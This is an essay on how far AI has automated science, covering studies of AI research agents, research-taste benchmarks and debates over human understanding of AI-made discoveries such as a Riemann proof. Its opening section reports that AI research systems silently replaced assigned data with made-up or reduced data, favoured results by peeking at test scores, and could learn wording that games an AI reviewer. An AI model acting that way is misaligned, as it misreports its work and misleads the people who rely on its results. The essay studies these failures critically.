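A paper written by AI can look sound even when the research behind it is not. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task invented so that neither could have seen it before. They checked whether the systems chose convenient datasets, used test data during training, reported only flattering measures, or selected results after seeing how they turned out.

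Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 used test data for training, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose flattering measures. But they found that both chose data poorly. When Agent Laboratory had to pick from 20 datasets, it chose the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever order they were in. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group of datasets 18% of the time when it did not know how well earlier methods had performed, and 47% of the time when it did. Both systems sometimes replaced the data they were given with a smaller sample or made-up data, and did not mention this in the paper.

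The most serious problem was how the systems selected results. Researchers normally keep a test set aside to judge a finished method, because the more methods they try on it, the more likely one is to score well by chance. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of doing well on a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. Luo and colleagues gave the systems five candidate projects, then swapped the test scores so that the project that did worst in training had the best test score. Both systems tended to favour projects with high test scores even when their other results were poor.

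Reviewers would have trouble noticing these faults. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for them. It was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and a record of what the system had done. Journals could therefore catch more faults by asking for the code and records, although they would still miss many.

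Newer systems still make mistakes of this kind, but some also catch them. *SplatLab* (2026) describes a system that studies ways to build three-dimensional scenes from images. Its "falsifier" component tries to prove the system's own results wrong. Without the falsifier, five of the 16 winning results failed checks that the developers had held back, compared with none when it was used. This is encouraging, but 16 results are too few to show that the problem has gone. If one result in six were still faulty, a sample of 16 would show no failures about 5% of the time.

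Some newer models also design good checks without being told to. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), AI agents investigated problems in simulated laboratories. 36% of the experiments they requested in successful runs were not in an expert's plan, and most of those were controls. This figure excludes unsuccessful runs, which may have contained worse experiments. Three agents independently devised a small trial that could distinguish a clot in a sample from a missing ingredient.

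The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a system in which one language model judges another can learn whatever wording raises the reviewer's score, whether or not the argument is good. Once accepted, a false result may become the basis for later work. Nine of the AI research systems in the survey could complete the whole cycle from hypothesis to revised hypothesis, but only one of them, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates modern language models, had outside confirmation from physical experiments.

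Physical experiments are harder to fake, but they can be noisy. In Ginkgo's early tests, the yield from identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. Even the average of four copies would typically be off by about 20%, enough to hide most real improvements. GPT-5's notes had identified the problem, but staff fixed it by changing some of the solutions so that robots could measure them more accurately. This reduced the typical variation to 17%. Without the change, equally precise averages would have required more than five times as many copies of each mixture.

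Experiments also take time, though not always for biological reasons. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, but the project took six months. Much of the rest presumably went on preparing materials, running hundreds of plates and improving the process, and better automation could shorten all of these. It could not shorten the follow-up in a drug trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years.

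*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes tests with an atomic-force microscope, which maps surfaces by moving a tiny probe across them. AI models that answered questions about the field well were not reliably good at the practical work. The paper also describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes new materials. In January 2026, A-Lab's developers published a correction that revised their claims about which materials were new and how well it had made them.

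### How the fields compare

The table shows how far AI had taken over research in six fields by late 2026.

| Field | Cost of checking a result | Physical work | Stage of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computing time for a formal proof, or an expert's time for an informal one | None | AI has proved major conjectures, sometimes without human help |
| Machine learning | Computing time, which is cheap for small models and very expensive for large ones | None | AI can carry out whole projects, but quality varies |
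| Analysis of biological data | An expert's time, and sometimes a second dataset | Already done by whoever collected the data | AI does the analysis, while people supply the data and judge the conclusions |
| Online psychology | Payments to volunteers | None for simple tasks on a screen | AI runs repeated experiments on topics that people choose |
| Protein production | Materials and about a day per test | Robots do most of it, with people preparing and loading materials | AI chooses the mixtures within limits that people set |
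| Drug discovery | Tests on cells, then animal studies and clinical trials that take years | A great deal | AI proposes drugs and analyses data, while people run most of the tests |

AI works most independently where its results are easy to check. By King's definitions, The AI Scientist comes close to level 4, since people give it only a broad subject. Co-Scientist is closer to level 2, because people must choose among its proposals and test them. But a new leukaemia treatment would be worth far more than a machine-learning workshop paper, so AI's help is not necessarily most valuable in the fields where it works most independently.

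The time needed to check a result can also vary enormously within one field. Auto-Psych can test within days which sequences of coin flips look random to people, but testing whether a therapy prevents depression for ten years takes ten years. AI may therefore take over the quick questions in every field long before it takes over any field completely. If funders judged scientists by the number of results they produced, scientists would have a reason to avoid the slow questions, where they would still be needed most.

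Choosing the right experiments saves money as well as time. Smith and colleagues note that most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory comes from materials rather than staff. If a laboratory spends $1 million a year on materials, someone who could get the same results with 20% fewer experiments would save it $200,000. That is enough to cover a good salary, but the laboratory would have less reason to hire that person if an AI model could choose the experiments just as well for less money.

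## Choosing which questions to study

People who expect AI to take over proofs and experiments often expect humans to keep choosing what to investigate. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, would give machines the "number-go-up tasks", where a score measures success, and leave people to decide which scores are worth raising. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) accepts that AI may help to find promising questions, but denies that this determines what mathematicians should regard as deep or worth understanding. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

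These views are compatible, because choosing a question requires both predicting what the research will achieve and judging how much that would matter. For example, a funder might have money for only one of two projects, one that might cure a disease that blinds 2,000 people a year and one that would map the galaxies of the early universe. Some people and machines will be better than others at predicting whether the cure will work, but no experiment can show whether saving those people's sight matters more than making the map.

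Suppose a funder must choose between a project to find a cure, which has a 50% chance of success, and a project to produce a map, which has a 90% chance. The funder should choose the cure if it would be worth more than 1.8 times as much as the map. If a better forecaster then puts the cure's chances at 10%, the cure would have to be worth more than nine times as much. The new forecast may change the decision, but it isn't evidence of how much the cure is worth compared with the map. Evidence that AI forecasts better than scientists is therefore a reason to trust its 10%, but not to let it decide what the cure is worth.

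### Choosing experiments

Research judgement, or research taste, is the ability to tell which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part that concerns experiments. It gave 20 AI models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. Each model proposed its own experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts also took part, under the same limits and with the same coding model, but without AI help in designing experiments. Only the best expert attempt at each problem counted.

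They scored each model by its efficiency:

efficiency = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

where both times are those needed to reach the same result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, however long they took, has improved much more slowly and doubles every 14.6 months relative to the experts' results.

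The model was also about 30 times cheaper, at $282 a run against $9,123 for an expert. Forty hours on the chip cost $100, so an expert who needed half as much computing as the model would have saved $50, much less than an hour of the expert's pay. In research that spends millions on experiments, the same skill could save enough to cover a salary, provided that people's judgement is still better there.

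Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The people who made the strongest attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. An AI reviewer examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found only components that were already in the published literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so this is not evidence that people were more inventive.

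Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments in these runs, given the earlier experiments and their scores. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation would allow.

In all of this, people had already chosen the problem and usually a way to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the experts, who always had the measure, might also have struggled without it.

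### Choosing between proposals

Judging a whole proposal is closer to choosing a question. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had an AI model write proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

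Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so Fable 5's 60% is at the top of that range. Baig and colleagues caution that so few pairs make it hard to tell which models are better.

The human figure somewhat overstates how well people do. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They reached 77% after talking, which the models could not do, and on pairs that Baig and colleagues had selected because the researchers felt sure and the scores were far apart.

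A deeper problem is that nobody carried out the proposals. The test measures agreement with researchers, and a model that disagreed with them might have been right. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026, so an excellent proposal that nobody else had thought of would count as a miss. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did much worse on the concrete approaches.

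### Why models can do well on one test and badly on the other

A model that can improve its research by learning from experiments may still be unable to pick the better of two proposals by reading them. In TasteVal, the model sees the result of each experiment before it plans the next and can abandon a bad idea within hours. In TASTE, it must give a single verdict with no result to learn from. The tests also define success differently, since TasteVal compares models by a measured result and TASTE uses researchers' opinions of a proposal, which depend partly on what they consider important.

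Political science shows the same contrast. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

If feedback explains the difference, AI should become good at choosing questions first in fields where results arrive quickly, such as machine learning. People might keep an advantage for longer in fields where a question takes ten years to answer. But they also get little feedback in those fields, and nobody has shown that they forecast well there. A funder who kept scientists on for their foresight would want to see a record of their past predictions.

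### Whether better forecasts would narrow science

AI can change which questions scientists study even when people make every choice. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers reported research that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. However, research that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than research that did not, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

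The career figures may partly reflect who adopts new tools early, since ambitious scientists with large laboratories would probably have published more anyway. The narrowing is small, and most of the papers are older than today's AI research systems. Hao and colleagues found that work using AI tends to move towards topics with plenty of data. An AI tool that learns from thousands of examples is of little use where data are scarce, as in the study of a rarely seen beetle.

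Better systems could correct part of this. A model that can reason from a few observations, or direct a robot to collect more, gives scientists less reason to crowd into topics that already have large datasets. But better forecasts could narrow science in another way. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment, and exactly one of two possible approaches works. A trusted AI model gives the first approach a 70% chance. If every laboratory chooses the approach with the best odds, there is a 30% chance that all ten fail. If one laboratory tried the other approach instead, the field would be certain to find the treatment, assuming that any laboratory using the right approach succeeds.

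If a more accurate model gave the first approach a 90% chance, the risk of failure would fall to 10%, but putting one laboratory on the less likely approach would still remove that risk. A better forecast would help the ten laboratories less than a reason for one of them to accept worse odds. A funder could provide that reason by keeping a wide portfolio of grants, and could ask an AI model to design the portfolio. Narrowing is therefore weak evidence that people must choose the questions, but better evidence that somebody has to look after the interests of the whole field, because no single laboratory has much reason to.

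### Deciding what is worth knowing

Braverman's case for human mathematicians holds even if machines are as good as they are at finding good questions. He thinks mathematicians spend too much time asking what will happen to mathematics, as if they were spectators, and should ask what they want to make happen. They used to be able to avoid that question because difficulty served as a rough measure of importance, and a proof that had defeated everyone for decades was obviously an achievement. Now that machines can produce hard proofs easily, he argues, mathematicians have to decide openly what counts as good research. AI "cannot decide what matters to *us*", though it can help mathematicians explore the options.

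To outsiders, this may look like mathematicians changing their standards because AI has beaten them at the old ones. Braverman replies that changing those standards is part of the job. If someone invented alchemy at noon, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for marking gold down by dinner. The comparison is a good defence of changing one's mind about the value of proofs, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a salary, because gold appraisers estimate what buyers will pay. Taxpayers can still decide how much mathematics to fund, even though mathematicians may decide for themselves which mathematics is beautiful.

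Even with very capable machines, somebody has to set priorities. *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026) points out that computation, energy and the time needed to check and understand an argument are all finite. It says mathematicians should help choose the questions, and different mathematicians should be free to follow different ideas of what is important. But an AI system could also set priorities, so scarcity alone doesn't show that people should.

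Heidari and Mohseni consider the most direct challenge to a human role, which is that an AI system that understood human values perfectly could choose research questions on our behalf. What people value is partly a fact about them, and a machine might learn it. Such a system might even serve the public better than scientists and funders do now, since they choose most questions with little input from the people affected.

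They accept all of this and still think people should decide. In their view, a community works out what it cares about by deliberating, and its priorities get their authority from that process. They compare this to an election, where an AI system's prediction of the winner would not replace the vote even if it were certain to be right. They would let AI propose research agendas and make many routine choices, but people would set the standards for judging the agendas, adopt agendas for reasons they could state, and keep real power to reject them.

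Whether the comparison is convincing depends on why one values elections. Someone who thinks a government is legitimate only if citizens chose it will probably accept it. But those who value elections mainly as a way to remove bad governments may ask why a vote is needed if an AI could predict the public good flawlessly. Heidari and Mohseni also reply that people need a check on AI that doesn't rely on the same AI. That reply is strong as long as nobody can confirm that a system understands and serves human values, which nobody can do now.

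But the election argument offers little reason to involve scientists in particular. If priorities get their authority from public deliberation, a patient or a taxpayer has as good a claim to take part as a biologist. Heidari and Mohseni give public institutions and affected communities authority over the goals of research, and give researchers authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretations. Scientists would still be useful for explaining what is possible, because a citizen can't sensibly choose between malaria research and dementia research without some idea of what the money might achieve. An AI system with a good record of forecasts might explain that too.

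### How many people would do the choosing

Braverman estimates that the academic mathematics research community in the United States has roughly 8,000 people. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release. If five mathematicians had each spent an hour per problem deciding whether it was worth attempting, the work would have taken 20,000 hours, or about a year for ten people.

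That may be too few, because good judges probably need to do research themselves. Braverman argues that mathematicians acquired their judgement through years of doing mathematics, and that a community is a credible judge of value only when plenty of its members are doing research. If each judge spent four days a week on research and one on choosing problems, the ten would become 50. Nobody has measured how much research a person must do to keep good judgement, but judges would have to spend almost all their time on it for the number to reach 8,000.

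If AI research grew to cover 100 times as many problems, giving each one the same care would take 5,000 judges instead of 50. But people probably wouldn't examine every problem. They could choose a few hundred broad goals and let AI systems work out the smaller questions, as King's level 4 systems would. Governments already do something similar when legislators set the budget for cancer research without choosing the individual experiments.

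According to Braverman, outside critics rarely complain that society wastes money on academic mathematicians, but civic-minded mathematicians often believe it does. Employing all 8,000 academic mathematicians at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $1.6 billion a year, a little over 1% of what American universities spend on R&D. At that cost, they are easy to keep if there is any good reason to do so. This argument is weaker in biology or medicine, where many more people work and the money could pay for experiments instead.

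## Human understanding as an aim of science

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every request correctly but explains nothing. It would seem to supply everything people want from science, and if only results matter, nothing of value would be missing.

Heidari and Mohseni think something would be lost if science were left to the oracle, because nobody could say why its vaccines worked or continue the work if the oracle disappeared. In their view, one indispensable aim of science is a lasting understanding of the world that people share and use for their own ends. They already assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so better models would not refute them. They don't claim that understanding is the only aim, and they don't need to, because the premise that research is valuable only for its results is false if research has any other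 value. It is much harder to show that understanding is valuable enough to justify paying scientists for it.

### Knowing and understanding

A patient may know that she shouldn't drink grapefruit juice with her cholesterol drug because her doctor told her. A pharmacologist understands that the juice blocks a gut enzyme that breaks down the drug, so too much of the drug reaches the blood. The pharmacologist can therefore guess which other medicines will cause the same trouble, and the patient can't. Heidari and Mohseni say that people can get knowledge by trusting a reliable source, but to understand something they have to grasp it themselves. Everything people learned from the oracle would be knowledge like the patient's.

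Writers on AI in science often conflate understanding nature with discovering what is true about it. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, write that "we do science in order to understand nature", but a few lines later they describe the purpose as discovering what is true about nature. The oracle would completely achieve the aim of discovering what is true, but it would give us hardly any understanding.

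People could also ask the oracle for explanations, and each explanation would be one more result. But if nobody could follow it, people would be no better off than before, because understanding requires a person who grasps the explanation, and a document can't supply that.

*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) uses a test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose typical consequences they can recognise without doing exact calculations. Krenn's own work includes a success and a failure by this standard. In 2017 one of his programs found a new way to entangle photons, that is, to link their properties however far apart they are. His team came to understand the discovery, though this kind of discovery usually takes them weeks to understand. More recently, he and two colleagues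 used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing designs. After half a year of analysis they could calculate what the detectors would do, but could not see why the designs worked.

A laboratory could still build those detectors, but the physicists cannot use the same trick in a different instrument without running the program again. If running the program is cheap, the practical loss is small.

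No physicist understands every part of a particle accelerator, so Heidari and Mohseni look for understanding in a community rather than in any one person. Somebody in the community has to grasp each part, because a group whose members all assume that someone else understands may understand nothing. The community must also pass its understanding on to new members, including skills that nobody can fully write down. Its members need to be able to explain a claim, to challenge it and reject it if necessary, and to continue the work without a particular AI system. Heavy use of AI is most likely to erode their ability to challenge or reject claims and to work without that system.

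### What understanding is good for

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons why understanding matters. One is that it is valuable in itself, a claim that is hard to prove or deny. Many people want to know how the universe began even though they have no use for the answer. But the claim doesn't establish how much a government should pay for understanding.

Understanding also helps people catch errors. An AI system that has been right about bacteria may be wrong about viruses, or may pursue aims that nobody intended. For now, this is a strong reason to keep human experts who can check its work. The reason is much weaker in the story of the oracle, whose answers contain no errors. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that it would also be weaker if someone solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend, and could prove they had. Understanding would then be useful mostly in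 case people lost the oracle.

Their remaining reason is self-government. People cannot contest or correct what they do not understand, so a society that only follows instructions does not really govern itself. They cite *After science* (2025), in which James Evans and Eamon Duede point out that AI may increasingly give people control over nature without understanding.

Chess players are already in a similar position. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* describes how grandmasters study the moves of chess engines and play better than any earlier generation, even though those moves are often "too far past the human frontier" to fully understand. For a while, people could still improve on an engine's play. In 2005, two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. After DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in 2017, a human partner added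 nothing.

Chess players risk little by following an engine's advice, because the game soon shows whether it was good. A government that follows an AI system's advice may have to wait decades to find out. Suppose a system recommended spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and predicted that this would not harm rainfall. If nobody could understand its reasoning, a parliamentary debate on the plan would be about whether to trust the system.

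Still, voters mostly need to know what the particles would do, and they can learn that without learning why. A perfectly reliable forecast might be enough to govern by. The argument from self-government is therefore strongest where people have reason to doubt the forecast, so it depends partly on the argument about errors.

Carter has a more practical worry, that AI systems might express their discoveries in concepts that don't match ours. He argues that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. His own example of the diabetes drug metformin suggests that they don't need to interpret very much. Millions of people have taken it, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Doctors needed to know the dose, the side effects and the results of trials. But as Carter points out, metformin came from a long series of human experiments, so people knew what they were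 making and what to test it for. If an AI system produced a discovery so strange that nobody knew what it was or what to test it for, the discovery would be useless even to someone who cared only about results.

### Theorems without explanations

Mathematicians have argued about results that come without understanding for longer than most scientists have. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The former mathematician David Bessis, who quotes Thurston at length in *The fall of the theorem economy*, writes that Thurston thought even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mainly because attempts to prove it led people to new mathematics.

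Universities nevertheless gave the best jobs to the people who proved the hardest theorems. Bessis thinks this used to make sense. Proving theorems is so hard for people that anyone who settled a major conjecture had almost certainly invented a new concept to do it, and theorems are much easier to count than concepts. He considers his best work to be two definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal, but he made his reputation by using one of them to solve a well-known problem. If an AI model can prove a theorem without producing a useful concept, a proof is no longer reliable evidence of a new concept.

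The Riemann hypothesis may be an example. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between existing areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. He compares the proof to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Zador is not a mathematician, and people have barely begun to study the proof, so they may still find new ideas in it. If they don't, mathematicians will know that the hypothesis is true but won't have learned most of what they had hoped to learn by proving it.

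Thurston published his views on proof in 1994, when no machine threatened his job, so this position did not begin as an excuse from people who had just lost, though Bessis admits that it can sound like one to outsiders. It is also widespread. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) lists among the values of mathematics that proofs show why their conclusions are true, and warns that automation could permanently destroy some understanding of the field. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central argument for results produced by automated tools. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. This support is good evidence of what mathematicians value, but taxpayers may have other priorities.

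Bessis, a mathematician who agrees with Thurston, still thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations of plasma containment if this brought fusion power sooner, even if nobody understood the solution for another century or two. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. A fusion reactor would heat homes even if nobody could explain the mathematics, but hardly anyone outside mathematics has a use for the Riemann hypothesis. The premise that only results matter is therefore nearly true of some research and far from true of other research.

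Unexplained proofs can also be less useful as results. The company Math Inc used AI to write a formal version of Maryna Viazovska's work on how to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The 200,000-line proof, according to Bessis, offered no clear set of definitions for others to build on. Making such a proof general and reusable is slow work that brings little recognition once someone else has claimed the first formal proof. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a part that people understand and "Mathslop", his term for mathematics that is correct but that nobody has ever understood. He also expects machines to get better at tidying up proofs, so this may not remain a job for people.

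### A test for handing work to AI

Heidari and Mohseni turn their principle into a test with two parts:

- **Human understanding.** AI may take over a task only if scientists, as a community, could still make sense of the resulting claims, defend them and challenge them without its help, and would keep the skills they need for this.
- **Human direction.** Accountable people must keep the judgements about which questions matter and what the findings mean.

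The result of the test depends on the kind of work. Someone reviewing the literature on a drug can let AI find and screen the papers, because the understanding comes mainly from putting their findings together. An anthropologist studying a village has to live there in person, because the research is done through the anthropologist's relationship with the villagers.

The Riemann proof is a harder case. It does well on direction, because people posed the question and decided that it was important, and Levent Alpöge, who released the proof, can answer for it. The theorem's statement takes up only about twenty of the 17 million lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, so people can read exactly what Alpöge and Claude proved.

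In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no paper explaining the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge gave its length as 60,000 pages and said most of it was probably unnecessary, so a much shorter explanation may exist.

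Mathematicians can challenge the proof only indirectly, by looking for faults in the software that checked it, but this is a real safeguard. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found several bugs in Lean and its proof checkers during 2026, and that he responded by building a checker with its own formal proof of correctness. Mathematicians used it on the Riemann proof. But someone who trusts the checker still hasn't learned any of the proof's ideas and could not adapt its argument to a new problem without AI.

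Heidari and Mohseni would call the result a verified finding, meaning a claim that people have checked by methods the community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. A verified finding may become an understood one later, and the Riemann hypothesis may do so without anyone reading Claude's proof. Landymore reports that a mathematician who had worked on the problem for over a decade has released a separate proof of under 1,000 pages. If that proof is correct, at least its author should be able to explain it.

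People can use verified findings before anyone understands them. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that condition. Heidari and Mohseni ask only that authors disclose when an argument depends on something nobody understands, which might take one sentence. They would have researchers first explain the findings that many other findings depend on, and those whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse.

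The first part of the test is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows whether people will understand a proof that doesn't exist yet. Taken literally, it might have forbidden Alpöge to start. Heidari and Mohseni don't want to forbid such work, and a ban would have meant a large loss. In practice, labelling the finished result is more useful than the test and takes almost no effort.

### The lives a cure would save

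The most serious objection to spending money on human understanding is that people may die as a result. If AI working alone could find a cure years sooner, keeping people in charge of the research might seem indefensible.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors need not wait for an explanation. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without that understanding. If clinical trials show that an AI-designed drug works, patients can take it while researchers find out why. This fully answers the complaint that patients would have to wait for an explanation of a finished drug, but it doesn't address the concern that human leadership could slow the search for the drug.

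They offer an exception for that case. Researchers could set understanding aside if the stakes were exceptional, a democratic process approved the decision, the researchers disclosed it, and the results got priority for later explanation. But it is hard to decide which stakes are exceptional. A pandemic that kills 50,000 people would probably qualify. A disease that kills 50,000 people every year is ordinary, yet delaying its cure by a year leads to just as many deaths. If the exception covered every such disease, it would cover much of medicine.

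Heidari and Mohseni also argue that when people use something nobody understands, they give up the ability to foresee and correct what goes wrong. How much this matters depends on the case. Suppose a funder can pay either to explain an existing drug or to develop a new one that would save 200 lives a year. The existing drug has a 1% chance each year of failing in a way that kills 10,000 people, and understanding it would halve that chance. Explaining the drug would save 50 lives a year on average, so the funder should choose the new drug. If a failure would kill a million people instead, explaining the existing drug would save 5,000 lives a year on average and would be by far the better choice.

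This calculation leaves out the value of understanding for its own sake and for self-government. To include them, the funder would have to decide how many lives they are worth, and Heidari and Mohseni provide no way to do that. They concede that money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones. I doubt many patients would give up 150 lives a year so that pharmacologists could understand a drug. The objection therefore mostly succeeds in medicine, except where an unexplained failure could be disastrous. It has much less force in pure mathematics, because lives don't depend on finding new theorems.

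### Trusting experts and trusting machines

Scientists have always relied on things they don't understand themselves. A biologist trusts a statistician, and both trust the people who built the microscope. Heidari and Mohseni consider the philosopher Ortmann's (2025) argument that relying on AI is no different, because both kinds of trust require only established reliability.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a biologist trusts a statistician, somebody still understands the statistics, and other people can question the statistician and hold her to account. If nobody understands an AI system's output, the whole community has a gap in its understanding. This makes little difference to someone deciding whether to take a pill, and there Ortmann seems to be right. Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge. Their point about the gap matters only to someone who already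 thinks human understanding is an aim of science, which the person defending the premise denies.

The point about questioning is stronger. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians value proofs because anyone can, in principle, check one without having to trust anybody else. Few people do, but everyone benefits if some can. A reader could also question an AI system, and might get a clearer answer than from the statistician, but would need to understand the subject to judge that answer.

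Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding serves human purposes only when people have it. They argue that this would hold even if AI systems counted as members of the scientific community, which would make the systems' understanding part of the community's. As reasons not to count current systems as members, they point out that the systems have no reputation to lose and that nobody can sanction them like a colleague, though they allow that this could change.

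Heidari and Mohseni's reply depends partly on how they define the aim. If it is good in itself for someone to understand the universe, it isn't obvious why that someone must be human. A machine that really understood it might add the same kind of value, and they leave open whether AI could ever have ends of its own that science should serve. Their reply is more convincing as a warning about dependence. People who cannot understand a system's reasoning are in a weak position if its aims differ from theirs, whatever status they have given it.

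Another objection is that scientists have always lost some understanding, and science has continued. Few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in the past the understanding usually moved to other people, such as the software's programmers, and that earlier tools left people to judge the results. AI, by contrast, can take over a whole project, including checking the results.

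Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more cases of the four-colour theorem than any person could survey, and mathematicians argued about whether this proved the theorem or merely showed that it was true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had devised its strategy and could understand both it and the program. People understand the program that checks the Riemann proof, but no one except perhaps Alpöge yet understands the proof's strategy.

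So this kind of loss is new, and whether it is bad depends on what people would have done with the understanding. Few sailors today can navigate by the stars, and most would say satellite navigation was worth losing that skill. They would feel differently if the satellites failed, which is a reason to teach the skill to some sailors, though not to all of them.

### Whether machines could teach us what they find

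AI might also help scientists understand the discoveries it makes. Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain these discoveries, answer questions, draw diagrams, and set exercises to test what scientists had learned. They note that people learn physics without examining their teacher's neurons, so scientists may not need to know what happens inside an AI model to learn from it.

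There is some evidence that machines can make their discoveries easier to understand. After struggling to understand earlier results, Krenn and his colleagues built a program called Theseus, which represents quantum experiments as simple graphs and removes whatever is unnecessary. When it solved a problem about entangling pairs of two-level particles, the physicists saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to particles with more levels. But people designed Theseus for this purpose, in a field they knew well. A program that could explain any discovery would be far harder to build, and some discoveries may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow.

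A fluent explanation can also make people think they understand something when they don't. De Regt's criterion offers a way to check whether they do. If physicists who have studied a new detector can predict roughly what will happen when someone moves a mirror, before anyone runs the calculation, they probably understand something about how it works.

Heidari and Mohseni would accept understanding that people gained from such a teacher. Their principle requires people to understand discoveries but not to make them, so it may not protect research jobs. If machines could both discover and teach, scientists could meet the aim by studying. People may need to do some research to keep their skills, but that is a separate claim about training. Krenn and Champion ask what would motivate scientists who had gone from explorers to passive students.

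Some mathematicians would clearly still be interested in understanding proofs. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to care less about being first to solve a problem and more about "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof".

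Nobody has proposed a number for how many people have to understand each result, but one is too few. If three people understand a proof, teach it to nobody, and each have a 5% chance every year of retiring or dying, there is about a 26% chance that none of them will be left after 20 years. With ten people, the chance is about 1%.

Having ten people understand each result would be feasible if results came slowly. OpenAI's October release contained 372 groups of results. If a mathematician could master five groups a year, it would take 744 mathematicians a full year to provide ten people for each group. That is about 9% of the academic mathematicians in the United States. If AI companies released that many results every week, it would take nearly 39,000 mathematicians, almost five times as many as the country has. Mathematicians would have to leave most of the results unexplained. Heidari and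 Mohseni accept this, and would let each field decide how large a gap to accept between the findings it has verified and those it understands.

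## What research does for the people who do it

Some scientists love research enough that they would want to keep doing it even if machines made every important discovery and explained each one perfectly. Science might then survive as a hobby, like chess, and taxpayers would have no more obvious reason to fund it than to fund a chess club.

### The comparison with chess

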